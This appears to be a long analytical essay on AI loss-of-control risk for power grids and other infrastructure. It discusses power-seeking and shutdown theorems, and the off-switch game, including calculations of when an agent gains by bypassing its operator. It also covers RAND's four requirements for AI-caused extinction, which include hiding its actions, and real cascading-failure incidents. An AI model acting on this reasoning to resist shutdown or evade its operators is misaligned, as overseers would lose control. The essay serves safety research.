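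Narrow controllers have no goals about themselves, and systems like them hold most of the authority to act on the grid today. This lack of goals is a common objection to Skynet scenarios, but it doesn't make the controllers safe. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in their playbook on loss of control, treat misalignment and "pure malfunctions" as separate triggers, and expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers solved misalignment completely. The objection also fails if engineers let an agent use a narrow controller as a tool, because the agent can then make plans and carry them out with the controller's authority.

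### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of Bostrom's thesis mathematically. They modelled an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues studied what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions, rather than how an agent behaves under a single one.

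A small example shows how the counting works. An agent can take one of two paths. One leads to an "off" state that it can never leave, and the other leads to three states, any of which it can settle in. Over a long enough time, its average reward is the reward of the state where it settles. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy is to avoid being switched off. If there were 999 other states to settle in, "off" would get the highest reward in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

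The general theorem covers forks where the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. For every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the larger side as favour the smaller one. Being switched off is a single dead end, so it is usually the less favoured side. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened the result in a toy example from at least half of the shuffles to at least three-quarters. They suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death the best outcome for a Pac-Man player. They also extended the theory beyond optimal policies to many other decision rules that can be redirected towards different goals by changing a parameter.

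"Power" here is defined as the best result an agent can achieve from a given state, averaged over a range of possible goals and excluding the reward for the starting state. The definition doesn't involve ambition or other people. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose freely between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better one.

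The proof makes strong assumptions: the world has a finite number of states, the agent can observe the current state, and it follows the best possible policy. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over the long run and hardly discounts the future, which poorly describes an agent that must finish one task by 6 p.m. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

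The phrase "most reward functions" is easy to misunderstand. The theorem counts every shuffle of a reward function equally, but designers try to choose a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues point out. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, stresses that the theorems describe tendencies across the space of possible goals, not facts about any particular agent. For an engineer deciding whether to trust one agent, the theorems imply that the design has to ensure the agent accepts shutdown, since a goal chosen without regard to shutdown would probably not include accepting it. They don't give the probability that the design has failed to do this.

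Seeking power also does not necessarily harm others. A grid operator that keeps spare generation ready is keeping its options open, which is good practice. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

### From possible goals to trained ones

Later theorems are meant to show more about the goals that training actually produces. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines two of them and finds that both depend on assumptions their defenders have not yet supported.

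Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only reward functions that lead to optimal behaviour in every situation the agent met during training, and treated them as equally likely. Under these assumptions, training does not constrain the agent's behaviour in new situations. If a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for "off" with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. The swapped function fits the training equally well. When there are many such states, only a small share of the possible reward functions favour shutdown.

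Thorstad replies that training teaches concepts, which carry over to new situations. A person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never had the chance to steal one before. A language model that has learned what theft is will probably do the same. This is a good argument against treating all the reward functions as equally likely, at least for large models, but it doesn't show which concept of shutdown a model has learned. Thorstad accepts that current training may include few shutdown requests and that adding more could improve safety.

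Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad argues that a human request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, so the agent should expect worse results from carrying on. Thorstad also argues that an agent that values human wishes will care whether it defies one, and gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

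Thorstad's broader point about instrumental convergence is that survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. If the control-room agent values both low costs and obedience to engineers, locking the engineers out advances the first goal but sets back the second. Whether the agent would do so depends on how it weighs the two, which Bostrom's thesis doesn't specify. Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe would frustrate most goals an agent might have. This point is much weaker for a city blackout, because an agent could lock out its engineers for a night and damage little else it values.

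Some researchers try to remove the incentive to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple maze games to be neutral about how long a game lasts while collecting coins efficiently in whatever time they had. The training worked almost perfectly in the mazes. But in one of Thorstad's examples, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and brings a second coin within reach. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra time were worth a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax and doubts that it is justified before researchers establish how strong shutdown resistance is.

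### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked instead what would make a machine keep its off switch working. In their game, a robot that could take some action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero.

Suppose the control-room agent wants to reroute power before a storm. It gives a 70% chance that this is worth +10 to the operators and a 30% chance that it is worth −20, because it would black out a district. Acting at once has an expected value of

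0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

If the agent waits and the operator always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one is worth zero, because the operator stops it:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The agent does better by waiting, even though it thinks the action is probably good, because the operator's decision gives it information that it lacks. Now let the operator be wrong with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A mistake either blocks the good action or allows the bad one, so waiting is worth

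0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e

This falls below 1 when e is greater than 6/13, or about 46%. An operator only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore still worth consulting. The threshold falls quickly, however, as the agent becomes more confident:

| Chance of harm, as the agent sees it | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Operator error rate at which waiting stops paying |
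|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | Any error |

The bottom row is an example of a general result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what the human wants has a reason to defer only if the human never makes a mistake. This is dangerous when the robot's confidence is unjustified. An agent that puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 30% will bypass an operator who is wrong one time in 20, even though the operator's veto would have been very valuable.

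The value of waiting also depends on the type of error the operator makes. An operator who approves everything adds no information, so waiting is worth 1, the same as acting at once. An operator who refuses everything makes waiting worth zero, which gives the agent a reason to go around them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which favours waiting. That may be wrong for a control room in a storm, where the most important requests arrive when operators have the least time. If wider integration sends each operator more requests, their error rate will probably rise, and a well-meaning agent would have less reason to defer. Integration could therefore have a limited effect on how a machine treats its operators, even without changing the machine's underlying goal.

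Later versions of the game relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original paper's bell-curve beliefs and formula for human error typically unrealistic, and solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends a signal about their preferences and the robot estimates the rest with a learned model. If the human can make mistakes in this version, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty isn't always enough.

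An agent that doubts everything is less useful because it keeps asking for guidance and gets little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of value grew as they gave the robot more actions to choose from. They also don't think machines should always defer to people. For example, they say it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to have a big red off switch within the child's reach.

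The game's most important assumption is that the robot is trying to maximise the human's benefit but doesn't know what that is. This excludes an opposed goal, and without it the result reverses. Suppose rerouting power is worth 10 to the agent regardless of the effect on the city. Acting at once is then worth 10, while waiting for a perfect operator is worth only 7, because the operator refuses 30% of the time. The operator's judgement no longer carries any information that the agent can use.

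An agent like this would still wait if getting around the operator carried a penalty of more than 3, for example because the attempt was difficult or would probably fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such a penalty out of their model but mention it as a possible addition. The penalty would include the effect of engineered safeguards. Safeguards can make an opposed agent behave well without changing its goal, but only while the agent expects them to work.

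The narrow controller makes no such calculation. It has no beliefs about what operators want and no way to bypass them, so its off switch works like the switch on a pump.

### Are people projecting human ambition onto machines?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known objection to these arguments in 2015. Michael Shermer quotes it in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017). Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence and assume that very clever robots would develop goals like deposing their masters. He argued that an AI might just as well solve problems with no desire to dominate anyone. Shermer adds that talk of a computer "wanting" something implies that it has emotions.

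Pinker's objection works against the films, where Skynet becomes self-aware and treats humanity as an enemy, but not against Turner and colleagues' theorem, whose agents have no rivals, status or feelings. Shermer's point about wanting fails for a similar reason. A chess program gives up a pawn for a better position without desiring anything, and a planning program could keep itself running without desiring to.

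Pinker is right that intelligence alone doesn't supply a motive. The power-seeking argument depends on the machine having a particular kind of goal as well as an ability to plan, and many possible goals would lead it to cooperate. But Pinker's alternative, that AI might naturally develop "along female lines", is also a guess about psychology, and no better supported than the one it replaces. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of ambition, fear of death and stories about rebellious computers. A model could imitate those patterns without calculating that they would help it achieve a goal, so it might acquire human psychology from its training data even if nobody projected it there.

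Shermer also relies on a chain of conditions from the roboticist Alan Winfield. People would have to build an AI equal to a human. The AI would have to understand how it works, improve itself to superintelligence and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to shut it down. Each extra condition makes the whole chain less likely, but a Skynet scenario doesn't need all of them. An agent with authority over a region's circuit breakers could do great harm without improving itself. Shermer further argues that slow progress would leave time to build in checks at each stage, but this argument is less convincing now than when he made it.

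### Intelligence without access

Another objection is that intelligence achieves little without access to anything. An isolated program can't open a circuit breaker, however good it is at proving theorems. Sienicki and Sienicki largely agree. They say a system's effective power depends on its autonomy, resources, delegated authority and links with other systems, as well as its cognitive abilities. They don't claim that each of these always increases the danger. Links between systems, for example, can strengthen oversight as well as spread harm.

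Limited access is the best reason to expect that most capable models will never be in a position to act like Skynet, but access changes. A utility might introduce a control-room agent as an adviser and later let it act alone, as Swissgrid did with its Optimizer. Sienicki and Sienicki note that access restrictions at the start of a deployment are poor evidence of the limits that will apply later. An agent that can only write text may also have effects through people who follow its advice, such as an operator who opens a breaker on its false recommendation.

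### RAND's extinction study

Most of these arguments concern whether a machine would try to harm people. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, examines whether a machine that did try could kill everyone. The physical scientist Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

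The team judged that nuclear war did not refute the hypothesis, because even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people were too numerous and too spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. Engineered pandemics were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. To cause extinction, the AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether this was likely but did not rule it out.

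Deliberately heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report calls this "a true extinction threat" but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

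The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer concludes that it would be extremely hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. An AI would need four capabilities to do so and would fail if it lacked any one of them, Vermeer writes, and none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer also considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

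Human extinction would be much harder to cause than a Skynet scenario, since Skynet's missiles leave survivors. The nuclear exchange that RAND considered survivable for the species would still be the worst event in human history. The RAND study is therefore good evidence that an AI with access to missiles could not easily kill everyone, but very weak evidence about whether an AI would attack its operators or whether they could stop it.

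The fourth requirement matters at smaller scales as well. An AI that understood how much its power stations and data centres rely on human workers would have a strong reason not to attack, or at least to wait. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that people would probably never regain control once they had lost it, so an AI would have no need to hurry and could make people do much of the work. This answers RAND's doubts about isolated survivors, but it assumes that the AI has already won and can hold its position, and RAND found most of the difficulty in reaching that point.

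### Catastrophe without hostility

In a failure-mode analysis published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI catastrophe requires neither hostility nor consciousness, and that poorly specified goals, human misuse, careless organisations or competition could each start one. This seems at first to contradict RAND's finding that extinction required an intention to cause it.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. On extinction they are as cautious as RAND, and for similar reasons. People live in many places and can adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors. A permanent loss of influence requires no attack, because people could lose control of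 decisions passively and become unable to regain it.

A machine could intend to harm people without hating them. It could pursue a plan to disable its operators because the plan scores well, which is the same reason it pursues a plan to reduce costs. Such a machine can meet RAND's first requirement while Sienicki and Sienicki's main claim is also true of it.

The analysis gives no probability for any of this. It centres on the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them, written G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). Sienicki and Sienicki admit that neither term has an agreed scale. They use the gap to organise questions, so a utility can't use it to judge whether its own gap is dangerous.

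A goal may favour resisting shutdown in a mathematical model, but a trained system will resist only if it has learned a policy that acts on this incentive and has some action available that could affect the shutdown. For the narrow controller, engineers can check the inputs and outputs and find that neither condition holds. For the general-purpose agent, they can remove some of the actions, but they can find out what policy it has learned only by studying the system itself.

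## How failures spread between connected systems: models and accidents

Operators have lost control of grids, vehicles and weapons many times without any machine having a goal opposed to theirs. Often a small fault spread through connections that people had made for good reasons. These accidents are the best available evidence on whether connecting systems makes safeguards and recovery more likely to fail. Two theories, one from sociology and one from physics, give reasons to think it does.

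### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, partly in response to the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have catastrophic accidents because they combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when each step quickly follows the last, leaving little chance to stop the process. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a timetabling error can wait a few days. A dam has tight coupling but simple interactions, while a nuclear plant has tight coupling and complex interactions. Perrow called accidents in systems like the nuclear plant normal because they come from the system's design, not because they happen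 often.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) treats this kind of confusion as what separates a normal accident from an ordinary component failure, which operators can understand. It also describes how, in Perrow's theory, no large organisation can eliminate both complexity and tight coupling, because centralising reduces complexity but tightens coupling, and decentralising does the reverse.

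AI could make a system more interconnected or more tightly coupled. A control-room agent that reads alarms, emails and market prices creates links between things that used to be separate. Swissgrid tightened the coupling of one small process when it removed human approval from its Optimizer.

Other researchers doubt that such accidents are inevitable. Some studied how organisations that run nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids avoid catastrophic errors. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applies their work to AI and argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI must together form a "high-reliability organization". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) attributes the Three Mile Island accident partly to culture, as staff had handled years of minor anomalies with improvised workarounds that gradually became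 standard practice. Perrow also accepted that not every disaster was normal in his sense. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he blamed the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger explosion and Chernobyl on serious management failures.

The theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. Thirty safe years on an aircraft carrier could be due to good management, or a normal accident may just not have happened yet. Perrow's two properties are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how likely an accident is.

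### Networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models the danger of integration mathematically. *Nature* published a version of the model in 2010. One network consists of power stations and the other of the computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer for control, and each computer depends on one station for power. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

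Suppose a random set of power stations fails. Their computers lose power and stop. Some of the surviving stations are now cut off from the main grid, so they and their computers stop too. The computer network has different links from the grid, so it breaks apart in different places, which disables more stations. This cascading failure continues until no more stations or computers fail, or none are left.

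Let p be the fraction of stations that survive the initial failure and k the average number of links per station. If the links are random, a single network keeps a working main body as long as

p × k > 1

Two interdependent networks with the same average number of links need

p × k > 2.46 (approximately)

With four links per station, a single network can lose up to 75% of its stations before its main connected group disappears, while an interdependent pair of networks collapses after losing about 39%.

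The collapse is also abrupt. As the pair passes that limit, the share of the original stations still working falls from about 31% to essentially zero. A single network that lost the same 39% would still have about 54% of its stations working, and further losses would shrink that share gradually. An operator who watched only the number of working stations in the pair would therefore get little warning.

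Highly connected hubs normally protect a network against random failures, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that they don't when two networks depend on each other. A hub may rely on a partner in the other network that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that partner is cut off.

Italy's 2003 blackout is a common real-world example. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), the failure spread from the grid into the communication system, which made the cascade worse. But the model makes strong assumptions. In it, every station stops as soon as its computer does, no computer has a battery, and the communication network's only use is to keep stations running.

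### When connections contain a failure

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) simulated cascading failures under more realistic assumptions. When a power line fails, its electricity moves to parallel lines according to the laws of physics, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and linked a growing share of the nodes to a communication network. The links let a control centre measure overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed.

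The researchers tried three designs, each time starting with the random failure of 5% of the nodes. In the first, the communication equipment had reliable batteries and kept working through a power cut. In the second, it became more likely to fail as the local power shortage grew. More coupling made the grid more robust in both, and full coupling made it most robust. In the third, generators and customers lost power as soon as their communication node failed, and every added link made the grid weaker. Korkali and colleagues consider the third design unrealistic because industry standards are meant to prevent this kind of dependence.

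Their result reverses Buldyrev and colleagues' conclusion for most grids, because the links carry help as well as failures. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) used a simpler model and found that having some links between two networks reduced the largest cascades, because each network could absorb part of the other's load, but also made small cascades more common.

AI might strengthen this protective effect. In *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026), a learned controller adjusted how easily current flowed through the remaining lines after one failed. This reduced frequency swings by 53% on average in a simplified model of the UK grid. Nobody has yet fully validated the controller with a real dispatching system.

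Infrastructure designers have to decide what equipment does when it loses its connection. A pump that keeps running on its last safe setting is much less dangerous than one that stops. But all of these benefits depend on a control centre that works as intended. The channel that lets a good controller cut demand across a country in seconds would let a hijacked or misaligned one do the same, and neither kind of model includes that possibility.

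### Backups that fail together

Engineers usually protect important equipment with backups. If each of two backups fails once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a bug in software that they share. The chance of losing both is

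(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about once in 20,000 demands, or roughly 50 times as often. Nearly all the risk now comes from the shared cause. A third backup with the same weakness would cut the risk by less than 2%, while reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% would cut it by almost 80%. Making the backups different therefore helps much more than adding another copy.

The same reasoning applies when many operators use one AI model. Suppose 20 utilities each have an AI assistant that gives dangerous advice in one severe storm out of 1,000. If the assistants err independently, two or more will err in the same storm about once in 5,300 storms. If all 20 run on one model that makes the same mistake in the same conditions, all 20 will err together in one storm out of 1,000.

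The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but errors that happen at the same time do more harm, because a utility in trouble normally borrows power and repair crews from its neighbours and can't if they are all in trouble too. Real deployments would fall in between, because utilities give the same model different data, instructions and limits. Sharing a model also has a benefit, since a flaw that one utility discovers can be fixed for all of them.

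*SoK*, a review of general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), extends this concern to everything an AI system depends on, including its training data, cloud provider and updates. It warns that failures could spread through these dependencies, which maps of physical connections don't show. For example, two utilities on different continents, with no power line between them, could install the same faulty update on the same night.

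### The 2003 Northeast blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand and cost the United States an estimated $4–10 billion. Some parts of the country had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, where a software failure hid a series of ordinary faults.

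Shortly after 14:14, the program that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an event, with no sign that it had stopped. The rest of the system went on collecting accurate data, but the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. At 14:41 the server running the program failed, and its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. This is a clear case of common-cause failure, because the backup protected against a broken computer but received the same fault along with the software.

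FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about the servers but did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. Meanwhile, operators at a neighbouring utility called to report that a line had tripped. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A fourth major line tripped just before 16:06, and within about six minutes the region had split into disconnected islands.

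Protective relays acted without human input throughout the final cascade, but they followed fixed rules and involved no learned AI. The accident fits Perrow's description well because operators couldn't understand what was happening and the final stage was too fast for anyone to interrupt. But the Task Force concluded that people could have prevented it. FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees and installed an alarm to alert staff when its alarm system failed. Its staff also told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, though not in the same way.

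### The 2025 Iberian blackout

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years. It was also the first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Grids keep voltage down partly with generators and other equipment that absorb reactive power, the part of an alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields but does no useful work.

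Power had been oscillating across the grid that morning. Operators damped the oscillations, but the steps they took left lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Many renewable generators ran in a fixed mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spain also had shunt reactors that could absorb more, but operators had to switch them on by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected when the crisis began.

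- **12:32:57:** Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. They stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose.
- **12:33:16:** Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17:** A further 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces.
- **12:33:21:** All the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

The sequence took 24 seconds. Automatic systems then cut off customers, which is the standard defence when generation is too low. This could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because reducing demand tends to raise voltage further.

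The expert panel found many interacting causes, and learned AI was not among them. No equipment behaved as if it were resisting its operators. The generators disconnected to avoid damage, some at settings that did not match the rules or the needs of the grid. More automation might have helped, because people could not switch on the remaining reactors in time. The disconnection from France appears to have contained the failure, and the rest of Europe's grid was undisturbed apart from a small area of southern France near the border.

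### Data centres leaving the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a power line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. As designed, the line's controls tried to restore it three times from each end, which resulted in six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes what happened next in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

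Many data centres had controls that typically switched the building to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute, and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, most of it at the same moment. The frequency and voltage rose, but not dangerously, and operators brought the voltage back to normal.

Every device worked as designed, so a search for a broken part would find only the lightning protector. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method for accidents like this called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when controls fail to keep a system within safe limits. An associated technique, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has four steps:

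1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and receives information.
3. Find the commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, for example through a bad rule, a faulty sensor, a delay or a controller's wrong picture of the process.

In Virginia, the hazard was too much demand dropping off the grid at once. The unsafe command was to switch many sites to backup power while the grid was recovering normally. Each building's controls gave this command because they monitored only their own supply and had no information about what the other buildings were doing.

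Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI. They point out that a system could become dangerous even if every AI in it operated exactly as trained. Their framework doesn't address alignment, and they leave open whether it would work for AI far more capable than today's. It is therefore better suited to analyzing malfunctions and the gradual loss of human oversight than a system that plans against its operators.

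A larger version of the Virginia event happened two years later, on 22 July 2026. A line failed, apparently because of badly tightened bolts, and about 3,800 megawatts of demand switched to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. About three-quarters of that demand switched first, which raised the voltage enough to make the rest switch too. PJM rebalanced the grid within nine minutes.

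Some of these data centres may have been running AI, but the switching followed simple rules and involved no learned model. The data centres protected their own equipment by disconnecting without the grid operators' consent. This is a mild example of how separate controllers with reasonable goals can work against the system as a whole. The response has also been slow. NERC published its warning in January 2025, and the new standards it is due to file by the end of 2026 will not yet set a minimum level of disturbance that data centres must tolerate.

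### Waymo's cars in a power cut and on a freeway

Two incidents with Waymo's driverless taxis did involve learned AI. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak and turned off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

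This is almost the opposite of a rebellion, since the cars got in the way because they were waiting for human guidance. In the off-switch game, waiting for a human does no harm unless the human makes a mistake. Here, waiting did cause harm, which rose sharply because every car needed help for the same reason. If 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, staff who can answer 300 requests an hour can easily keep up. If a power cut makes each car request help once an hour, the backlog grows by 700 requests an hour. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. That probably makes the next power cut safer, but it also gives the cars more authority to act alone.

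The other incident led California to ban Waymo from its freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). A video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the state restricted the company's permit on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

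Waymo's cars shared a weakness at road closures because they ran the same software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists five occasions on one day in April when the cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in closed construction zones that led to a recall of about 4,000 cars.

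The car that drove around the police failed to respond to people trying to control it, but nothing in these reports suggests that it understood the officers' purpose and chose to defy them. Its failure to recognise an unusual traffic stop was a malfunction. The company and the state kept control of the fleet, and Waymo took every car off the freeways without any reported resistance.

### Patriot missiles and a Soviet false alarm

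During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as a missile designed to attack radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, a fault had probably stopped the Tornado from identifying itself electronically, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Some of the battery's communication equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. Better integration with those units might have saved the aircraft.

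In April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the incident in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The crew saw what looked like an incoming missile and received an order to bring their launchers to "ready". The operators did not realise that this would make the system fire, because it was in automatic mode.

The Patriot used fixed classification rules, not learned AI, but these deaths show most clearly how a weapon can kill people on its own side without having a goal that conflicts with its crew's. A US Defense Science Board task force criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust its software. Such trust is also a problem for human supervision of machines more generally.

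In the best-known false alarm of the Cold War, just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false and reported it as a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would probably involve many more missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

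The five warnings all came from one system with one flaw, so they were little stronger as evidence than a single warning, though they may have seemed like strong confirmation. Ground radar was valuable because it could not fail in the same way. The software involved no learning, and nothing about the event resembled a rebellion. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, so nobody can say how close the alarm came to causing a war. If the satellites had been able to trigger a launch directly, a malfunction could have launched the missiles, which is how the Skynet scenario begins.

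### What case reports leave out

| Event | What acted | Learned AI involved? | Closest thing to rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 Northeast blackout | Alarm software and protective relays | No | None |
| 2025 Iberian blackout | Generator protection and manual switching | None among the causes found | None |
| 2024 Virginia load loss | Controls that count voltage dips | No | Data centres left without operators' consent |
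| 2025 San Francisco power cut | Waymo's driving software | Yes | None, since cars waited for people |
| 2026 freeway incidents | Waymo's driving software | Yes | A car tried to pass a police traffic stop |
| 2003 Patriot shootdowns | Rules for classifying targets | No | One system fired when its crew did not expect it to |
| 1983 Soviet false alarm | Satellite warning system | No | None |

These cases were chosen because they are well known and instructive, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. The public record also omits most near misses. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before 2003, but those failures drew little attention because no blackout followed. The public did not learn about Petrov's decision until the 1990s. Militaries and companies may hold records of many similar events. Successes are even harder to see, because nobody investigates a blackout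 that an automatic controller prevented. The record is therefore too incomplete to show whether integration has caused more large failures than it has prevented.

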